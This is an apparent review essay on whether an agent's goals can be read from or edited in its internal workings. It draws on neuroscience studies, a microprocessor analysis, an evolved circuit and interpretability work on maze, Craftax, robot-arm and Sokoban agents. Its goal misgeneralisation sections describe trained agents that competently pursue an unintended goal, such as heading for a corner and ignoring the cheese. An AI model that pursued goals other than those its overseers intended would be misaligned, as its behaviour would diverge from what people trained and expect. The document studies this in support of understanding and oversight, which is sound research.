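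Reading the goal from the cells' activity is harder than switching it on. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded the neurons through an optical fibre while hungry mice received a food pellet. Activity fell within seconds of the pellet's arrival, not gradually as the mice ate, as the researchers had expected, and 96% of the drop came before the first bite. After five minutes the signal was down by 37%. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54%. When it was in a container that let the mice see and smell it but not eat it, the signal fell by 39% within two minutes. In mice that weren't hungry, the pellet had no effect on the signal, but peanut butter still lowered it by 24%.

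AgRP neurons fall quiet before a mouse starts eating, so an investigator who took low activity to mean that the mouse wasn't seeking food would be wrong just as the meal began. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) proposes that the neurons keep the mouse eating by releasing a chemical signal that outlasts their firing. If so, part of what keeps the mouse eating isn't visible in the neurons' firing at the time.

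High activity is ambiguous too. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015) reports that in mice with constant access to food, cells that were probably AgRP neurons fired more in the afternoon than in the morning, although mice eat very little in the afternoon. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (2025) reports that activity also rises soon after mice lose access to food, well before their energy stores run down. In *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice* (2020), activity rose when experimenters cooled the platform under a mouse from 30°C to 14°C. High activity can therefore reflect an empty stomach, cold or the removal of food, and it doesn't always lead to eating.

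These experiments provide good evidence that one population of cells drives food-seeking, but they reveal much less about the mouse's aims as a whole. It also drinks, hides, mates and looks after its young, and the activity of its hunger neurons doesn't show whether it would give up a meal if it smelled a cat.

### Neurons that track the value of an offer

*Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reports an experiment in which monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, changed their activity with the value of the juices on offer. Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) explains that these cells place different goods on one scale, so the brain can compare apples with oranges.

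Later work sorted the neurons into three groups. Some track the value of each offer, some track the value of the offer the monkey chooses, and some track which juice it chooses. The first group supplies the input to a decision, and choices depend causally on it. The other two reflect the result. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical stimulation of the area can disrupt the comparison without changing the offer values.

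In monkeys, experimenters have found quantities that rise with preference, shown that choices depend on them, and disrupted the step that compares them without disturbing the quantities themselves. We had no such evidence for the agent that always picks left, so its two stored numbers could have been rewards, penalties or unused leftovers.

Even so, nobody can read a value straight off a neuron. The firing rate $r$ of an offer-value cell depends on the range of values available at the time:

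$$r = r_0 + c\,\frac{V}{\Delta V},$$

where $V$ is the value of the offer, $\Delta V$ is the range, and $r_0$ and $c$ are constants. Take a cell with $r_0 = 5$ and $c = 20$. If offers range from 0 to 2, an offer worth 1 makes it fire 15 times a second. If they range from 0 to 10, the same offer produces only 7 spikes a second, and it takes an offer worth 5 to reach 15. A brain that compared the raw rates of two juices with different ranges could treat an offer worth 1 as equal to one worth 5. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), changing the ranges doesn't change what monkeys prefer, so some later step must correct for them. An investigator who found the cells but missed the correction would get the monkey's preferences wrong.

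The scale also comes partly from behaviour. An experimenter learns from a monkey's choices that it values one drop of a favourite juice as much as three drops of another, and can then look for cells whose activity follows this ratio. Finding them confirms the preference and helps explain how it leads to a choice, but doesn't show where the preference came from or what the monkey would seek outside the laboratory, where no experimenter chooses the options.

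### What a complete wiring map predicts

Both successes began with a small part of the brain and a behaviour people already recognised. A more ambitious approach is to map every connection and work out the behaviour from the map. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known how they connect since 1986.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring predicts the signals that pass through it. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded the responses of the others. The combined results from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of the pairs were functionally connected, meaning that activity in the first neuron reliably changed activity in the second, either directly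 or through other neurons.

They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. The simulation got some broad patterns right, such as that pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But its predictions of the sizes of the responses were less accurate than always guessing the average. Adjusting the strength of every connection, and whether it excites or inhibits, to fit the measurements helped only a little.

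The wiring diagram leaves out at least two kinds of information about how neurons affect each other. First, it doesn't always show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. One sensory neuron has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour through one chemical, but excites it overall through another. Second, it doesn't show the chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding fluid, which reach cells they aren't wired to. A neuron called RID has few, weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly in normal worms. The responses shrank or vanished in mutants that can't release these chemicals properly. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

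The measurements also complicate the labels biologists had given single cells. Earlier work suggested that a neuron called AVJ promotes forward movement after a worm lays eggs, but stimulating it activated a neuron associated with moving backwards.

More recent work still finds a gap between wiring and signalling. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) groups neurons by their behaviour in a model built on the wiring, and these groups differ from those found in measured signals, although the two data sets don't cover exactly the same cells. Models that use recordings as well as wiring can do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes one that reproduces activity in the neurons that control movement, and its simulated network tends towards forward crawling when it isn't stimulated.

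The fruit fly provides more encouraging evidence for maps. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule for when to fire. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs in order to start feeding. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and set the unknown connection strengths by training the model to detect motion. Its responses matched many earlier recordings from real flies.

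A wiring map can predict a good deal about how a fly reacts to sugar or movement. But a starved fly and a fed one respond differently to sugar despite having nearly the same wiring, because hunger changes how strongly some of the connections act. The map alone doesn't show whether the fly is hungry, and hunger is the part of its decision-making closest to a goal.

### Neuroscience's methods applied to a microprocessor

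Researchers who misinterpret a brain usually have no known correct answer that would reveal the mistake. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried common neuroscience methods on a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers. They ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of the chip. They could record all 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip, and alter any of them.

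Electrical engineering students learn to understand such a chip as a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. It adds two numbers using an adder, which is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard analyses would lead to anything like this account.

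They began with lesions, the equivalent of brain damage. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to one more than the total.) The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding digits. If one game needs a certain operation before its first frame and the others don't, disabling that operation stops only that game. Testing a fourth game would probably change the list of transistors whose loss stops only one game. Someone who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that it contains Donkey Kong cells and Space Invaders cells.

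The lesions also show only what a game needs to run. Aponte's experiment with sated mice went further, because switching on the right cells produced the full feeding behaviour in animals that weren't eating. No transistor in the 6502 can make a console with a Pitfall cartridge start playing Donkey Kong, because the game is determined by the program in the cartridge, which the processor reads and carries out. Someone who searched only the processor would never find what makes the game Donkey Kong. Similarly, if an agent receives its goal in an instruction, the fixed machinery that carries out the instruction may contain no trace of that goal.

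Jonas and Kording next tested tuning, which measures whether a cell becomes more active when some feature of the world is present. For each transistor, they counted how often it switched on during the 100 time steps before a pixel appeared, and compared this with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightness levels. The five they display have no direct role in setting the brightness, and probably just behave differently at different stages of the game. Probes of artificial networks can mislead in the same way.

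The correlation analysis looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs showed very little correlation, which suggests that they act independently. Yet a model that treated them as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on at once. Weak correlations can have this effect because there are so many pairs. If $n$ units each vary with variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their sum is

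$$n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

If 64 units have pairwise correlations of only 0.05, the variance of their summed activity is more than four times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlations in nervous systems, and have often hoped it would reveal how neurons interact. The chip also produces this pattern, with very simple interactions between its parts, so the pattern is little help in identifying the kind of interaction that causes it.

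Some of the other analyses were more accurate. One averaged the activity within regions of the chip and tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's future activity. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip holds the results of calculations. But it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Two of them matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These are real features of the processor, but they don't explain how it runs a program.

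Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain in many ways and that their tests were a naive use of the methods. They also recorded only the start of each game, with nobody playing. A researcher free to choose the processor's instructions could make it repeat a single operation, and disabling transistors would then be far more informative. A researcher who knew that processors contain adders could also have searched for them. The hunger experiments had both advantages. The investigators already suspected a particular type of cell, and they studied it using a behaviour they could bring about and measure separately from other behaviours, such as drinking.

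### A circuit with parts missing from its diagram

People designed the 6502 and divided it into parts they could understand. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, studied a circuit that nobody designed. He used a chip whose small logic cells can take on different functions and connections, and had a computer program search for an arrangement of 100 cells that would output a high voltage for one tone and a low voltage for another. The tones had frequencies of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second.

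The program started with 50 random arrangements, each written as a string of 1,800 bits. It tried each one on the real chip and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It then made a new set of 50 by keeping the best arrangement and recombining and randomly altering the better ones. It repeated this for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. The task was difficult because the circuit had no clock, and the cells react in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Yet by around generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors.

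To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values, leaving each one fixed only if performance didn't suffer. He could fix 68 of the 100. Several of the remaining 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. One of them was crucial even though the result it computed was not passed to any other cell. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic effects. Later analysis indicated that they sit beside the paths of timing-critical signals and probably alter their delays slightly. Simulations of the circuit's logic never reproduced its behaviour.

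The circuit also depended on its physical surroundings. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when a light bulb heated the chip or an evening breeze cooled it. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Thompson's search rewarded circuits for how well they performed, not for how easy they were to understand. The resulting circuit relied on effects that a circuit diagram leaves out, just as the worm relies on chemicals that its wiring diagram leaves out. The circuit doesn't have a goal in the sense used here, since it has no alternative ways to bring about its output. But it shows that an investigator with a complete and accurate diagram can still be missing part of the mechanism.

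### What better access can and cannot solve

Artificial networks avoid many of these difficulties. A network's parameters and the rules for combining them fully determine what it computes from a given input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Its parts don't influence each other through connections missing from the diagram, as cells in Thompson's circuit did. Anyone who has the parameters can record every activation, copy the network, run it again on the same input and change a single number to see the effect.

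An experimenter can run a network through the same moment thousands of times and change something different each time. The worm experiment was more limited. The animals were awake but immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the recordings possible left the strain much less active than normal worms. Each recording lasted at most 40 minutes, with a stimulation every 30 seconds, so one worm could provide no more than about 80 trials. Responses varied between trials and between worms, and the experimenters couldn't return a worm to an earlier state to try something else. The mouse recordings were coarser because the optical fibre collected light from a whole population of neurons at once.

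So better access is a good answer to the problems that Randi and Thompson found, but a weaker answer to the microprocessor study, because Jonas and Kording already had nearly complete access. Their simulated chip was deterministic, and they could record everything and alter anything, but their analyses still failed to reveal how it worked. They also pointed out in 2017 that complex artificial networks remained opaque despite being just as accessible. Researchers have better tools now, but recording everything a system does still isn't enough to explain how it works.

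Access to an agent's internal workings makes it easy to test an explanation once somebody has one. An investigator who suspects that some activations hold an agent's destination can patch them into a run with a different destination and see where the agent goes. This is more like swapping game cartridges than disabling transistors, and it can show that a part determines which goal the system serves. If the agent acts in the outside world, an exact rerun also requires a record of the responses it received, because a website, for example, may have changed since the first run.

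## A network that solves mazes

Mazes are convenient for this kind of test because an experimenter can move the destination and watch where the agent goes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train networks to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes. Each network received an image of the maze and earned a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese.

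### Cheese in the corner

In the original game, the cheese is placed at random. Langosco and colleagues always put it in the top-right corner, so "reach the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a simpler version of the task, credits the idea to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger.

When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, still finding its way around walls it had never seen. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They also trained networks with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions made the mouse more likely to seek the cheese, but it kept some tendency to go to the corner until the region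 was quite large.

In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so its goal depended more on colour than on shape.

These experiments established the goals from behaviour. Another, in a game called CoinRun, shows how an investigator could go wrong by reading a goal from the most obvious part of a network. The networks have two outputs, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the agent runs to the right past obstacles and collects a coin beside the end wall. The actor had learned to go right, and when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times. But the critic's estimates were highest near the wall, whether or not the coin was there, so anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would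 have expected the agent to stop there.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of one of the maze networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

They first ran it in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that block. In each maze, the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in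 a straight line. An efficient mouse would count steps and ignore straight lines through walls, so Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it. The evidence is thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

The network processes the image as a stack of grids, called channels, in which each position corresponds to a part of the maze. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues plotted these activations for mazes with the cheese in different places. They identified by eye eleven channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

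To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely through the position of the cheese.

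A broader check gave a weaker result. In 30 mazes, the experimenters measured how much the replacement changed the probability of each move, averaged over all open squares. The change was 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it could be anywhere. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the first figure would be close to zero, so they probably carry other information too. The changes may also be much larger than average at the few squares where the mouse has to choose.

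### Changing one activation

Mini and colleagues then tried to redirect the mouse. They chose a place in the maze and, in one of the eleven channels, set the single activation at the corresponding grid position to +5.5. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese, which a fixed rule would not explain.

To measure how well the edit worked, they took the probability $p_i$ of the correct move at each of the $t$ steps on the shortest path to the target and calculated the geometric mean:

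$$P = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_t\right)^{1/t}.$$

For example, two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.6. In mazes 13 squares wide, with the real cheese removed, the average over all possible targets was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These figures are per step, so they are not the rate at which the mouse reached the target. At a constant 0.65 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

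The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so its usual path runs to the top right. The further a target was from this path, the less likely the mouse was to go straight there. The edit improved the mouse's chances at every distance, but those chances were much lower to begin with for distant targets. When the experimenters copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. Someone who tested the edit only on targets near the usual path would have thought it worked much better than it does.

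Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits may also have been less effective because one artificially high number is a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces.

They also steered the network with whole vectors. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects at once.

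Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context and stores them redundantly. The evidence for redundancy is good, at least for the cheese, because several channels track it and editing more of them works better. Whether the network has several goals depends partly on how we describe it, since a single goal of reaching the corner, with a detour for cheese if it is close, could explain many of the same choices. But the experimenters could weaken one attraction and strengthen the other, which suggests the two are at least partly separate inside the network.

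### A new location or a new goal

The edit may have changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, rather than the mouse's goal. Similarly, if someone falsely tells you that the bakery has moved, you will walk to the new address, but you will still want bread.

The steering results support this reading. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but apparently only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The vector therefore seems to represent where the cheese is rather than a general tendency to seek it. Mini and colleagues never made the mouse seek a new kind of object, which would have been a clearer change of goal.

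The attraction to the corner is even harder to replace. The corner was present in every training maze, so training may have built the attraction into the network's parameters. That could explain why subtracting the corner vector failed to weaken it, but so could a badly chosen vector.

### Reflexes in other small agents

A later project set out to test the proposal to retarget an agent's search. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, played Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game of gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The game seemed a good place to look for a planning process that could serve different goals, because it rewards many achievements.

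The experimenters trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several candidate goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the game's description of the agent's surroundings and inventory. That description often makes clear what to do next, so the experimenters learned nothing more about the goal from the activations. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

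Changing the parameters was more successful. The experimenters retrained copies of the agent for single aims, such as hunting cows, and transplanted some of the altered parameters into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 parameters, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy at the new aim. But each aim needed its own set of parameters, and the experimenters found no shared place where they could write an arbitrary goal. They suspect that the transplants strengthened reflexes, such as gathering coal when it is nearby.

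This result counts only weakly against a redirectable search. The probes could have missed a goal that the network stored in a more complicated form. Craftax may also be too easy to play by reflex, since the next useful action is often obvious. The transplant came from retraining, so it shows how small a change can produce a new aim, but not how the original agent represented its aim.

Another experimenter trained a small network to pick up coloured keys, switching the reward between blue and purple. At first the network took longer than one training phase to learn either task, but later it recovered a high score within each phase. Some useful structure must have survived the switches, which could be a changeable goal or just a general ability to move around and pick things up. The experimenter planned to test this by editing the network to fetch a colour it had never learned to seek, but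 had not yet located anything to edit.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. They trained many of the agents a second time with a different target. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

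The agents trained without distracting objects had surprisingly orderly preferences. Brown and Young scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Features of the first target also kept some of their value after the second stage.

Brown and Young explain this with a model that gives each feature a value $w$, where an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training changes these values until the target object reaches some fixed worth $V$. In the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn, the new values are

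$$w' = w + \frac{V - w \cdot \phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi,$$

where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the target and a 0 for the rest. Suppose $V$ is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 2 each. The agent then trains on a black cross, which is already worth 2 because of its shape. The missing 2 is shared equally, so "cross" rises to 3 and "black" to 1. Red still has a value of 2, so the agent would prefer a red ring to a black one, even though its latest training rewarded a black object.

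The full model uses ten values for each agent and allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training and could then predict the preferences of agents with two. But they didn't look for the ten values inside the networks, which have 4.8 million parameters each, and they trained each agent only once. Their results show that training an agent on a new target can leave an old preference in place, which is a problem for attempts to replace its goal by finding a single stored target.

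Other recent work has found parts of small agents that matter for a task but are not clearly goals. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies agents that carry a memory from step to step. Their behaviour usually took about 250 steps to settle, but only about 50 when they were given a settled memory at the start. Scrambling the most important components of that memory removed the benefit. The memory could encode how to solve a task without encoding why the agent pursues it. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an agent sorts shapes into buckets under one of two rules. One component of its activations was most active when the agent correctly moved a square to the second bucket, so it corresponds more closely to a particular action than to a goal.

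### Agents that receive their goal as an input

Redirecting an agent is easier when its designers have built in a separate input for the goal. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated robot that receives a direction towards its destination in this way. In a U-shaped maze, the robot succeeded in 45.8% of runs, and reversing the direction it was given cut this to 0.2%.

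 The engineers put that input there themselves, so the result shows that the robot uses it, but not that training would create one unprompted.

An instruction can play the same role. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) worked with π0.5, a much larger network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene with two bowls, the instruction is to put the bowl that is on the stove onto a plate. They left the text unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to replace the components for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". The robot then moved the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 runs, while swapping in random components never had this effect. Results varied between scenes, and a simple steering vector at twice its natural strength also worked in eight to ten of ten runs.

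Replacing the activations for the goal word alone redirected the robot only in early layers, up to layer 6 of 17 when the word specified a location and up to layer 2 when it specified an object. When the experimenters also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, they could redirect the robot as late as layer 13. This suggests that information about the goal spreads as the network processes it, so a late edit has to change many copies.

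Arghal and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their language model in text mazes. Patching single layers at the positions where they had decoded the model's map didn't change its moves. Patching had an effect only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the text describing the maze or just before the model's answer.

Finding one target and replacing it is therefore most realistic for goals that arrive from outside, provided that the investigator intervenes before the information spreads. Even then, the instruction may not be the only source of the goal. In one set of ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction, and Perales Valdes and Garg left out scenes where it could usually succeed without one. In such scenes, changing the instruction might make no difference, because the robot has learned what to do from the scene.

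The small agents give less reason to expect that goals acquired in training can be read from an agent's internal workings, but they also had little need for a general search. The mouse only had to find cheese near one corner, so a few local attractions were enough. A better test would be an agent that has to plan many moves ahead, as in the puzzle game Sokoban.

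## Networks that plan in Sokoban and chess

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area, following a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. The network learned only by trial and error. It lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off, and gained 10 for finishing the level. It had no built-in model of how boxes move and no built-in procedure for searching through moves.

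The network has about 1.28 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the early language model GPT-2 small, according to the slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues. It runs through its three main layers three times before each move, and its memory carries what it computes before one move over to the next.

### Signs of planning in the agent's behaviour

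Experimenters can give the agent extra time to think by repeatedly showing it the opening position before it moves. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, although it had not been trained to use them. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

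The agent also sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. Most of these loops begin within the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the loops gave the agent time to compute its moves, and several experiments support this. When they had the agent compute for six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced a loop with the same number of steps of computation without movement, the agent's next 30 or more moves stayed the same in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these often stood still instead of walking in loops.

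This behaviour suggests that the agent works something out before it acts, but doesn't show what. A large collection of rules of thumb might also improve with more time.

### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another network of the same design and looked for plans in its activations. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had computed information about its future moves that was hard to read from the board alone.

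The predictions formed connected paths on the board from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the path first followed a shorter route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had more time to compute. This fits with the pacing in the 2024 network. A probe's predictions matched the agent's later moves less well at the start of a loop than at comparable moments without a loop (a score of 51 against 68, where 100 is a perfect match).

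To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one, leaving the network to work out the rest of the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent then took the long walk in 90% to 99% of levels and the long push in 56% to 81%. Vectors from untrained probes worked in at most 34%.

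### How the network builds a path

Probes showed that the plans existed, but not how the network made them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 network again in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read much of its plan directly from single channels.

The network has 96 channels, with one position for every square of the board. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box off that square in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

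The network updates its channels by applying the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. A kernel computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its immediate neighbours, so information travels one square at a time.

Suppose a box is on square A at the left end of a corridor and the target is on square G at the right end. This table shows a simplified "push right" channel, with round numbers in place of real activations.

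| | A (box) | B | C | D | E | F | G (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate the channel at A, where the first push would start, and at F, where a push to the right would put the box on the target. One kernel then extends the path forward from A while another extends it backward from F. After two updates the two halves meet, and the channel holds the whole plan, which is to push the box right from A, B, C, D, E and F. Other signals, which mark targets and walls, add negative values that stop the forward kernel from extending the path past the target.

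To plan a turn, the network needs kernels that pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "push down" to "push right". These are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.

If there is a wall on D, it produces a negative value there in the "push right" channel. The kernels that extend paths also spread negative values, so the next updates lower the value at C, then B, then A, and the path to the right weakens. If the box could also go down and around the wall, that route can now replace it.

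The researchers saw this in a larger level, where a path growing backward from a target missed the turn it needed and ran into a wall. Negative values spread back along the path, and the path then took the turn. When the researchers made the values near the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

Sometimes two routes are equally good, such as down then right and right then down across an open area. The network starts to build both, but on the box's square the channels for the two directions suppress each other. The slightly stronger channel soon dominates, and the other channel's path fades. When the experimenters cut the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active.

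Only the channels for the near future compete in this way. Long-term channels store later pushes. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because the network can hold the second push in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first.

The network turns its plan into a move by copying the planned pushes into the channels for the agent's own steps, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. Other channels pick out the step at the agent's current position and pass it to the output.

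### How much of the network the account explains

The evidence is strongest for this last stage. Across 10,000 moments of play, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different action about 99% of the time by editing the channels that hold its next action. Editing worked 86% of the time for the box channels and 53% for the channels that represent the agent's steps. The last figure is low partly because they also tested those channels when the agent was pushing a box, when the channels don't matter.

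The evidence for pruning is more mixed. In 512 levels, the experimenters looked for moments when a path faded next to a negative value, then made that value positive. The path survived in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but only 49% in the short-term ones. The experimenters attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

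In another test, they erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. The network solved 58% fewer levels when they erased it from the 59 path channels, and about 11% fewer when they erased it from the other 37. So the path channels do most of the long-term planning, though the others also contribute.

The account also helped to repair a failure on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide, where a path's activation faded before it could reach the other end. Making the kernels that maintain the plan 20% stronger let the network solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide. Such a simple repair would have been hard to find without knowing roughly how the network works.

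The researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan. Even the labels they assigned are approximate. A simple statistical model given the board and the agent's future moves predicted the activations of the box channels with a correlation of 0.66, and those of the combined channels with a correlation of 0.48. A more flexible model might do better.

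They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starts, using an automated method that was less thorough than their manual inspection. If networks of this design generally learn the same solution, investigators can use what they learn from one to study others, though a transformer might solve Sokoban differently.

### The preference for short paths

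The network usually chooses short paths because they connect the box to the target sooner. The researchers found no sign that it stores the length of each path and chooses the shortest, even though every step lowers the score.

To separate the effect of a path's length from that of the time it takes to complete, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both paths were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one.

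In ordinary levels, the agent acts as though it prefers short paths, even though no known part of it compares their lengths. This preference comes from the speed at which the kernels extend a path, so someone who searched the agent's activations for it as a stored quantity would probably not find it, even though researchers understand this network unusually well.

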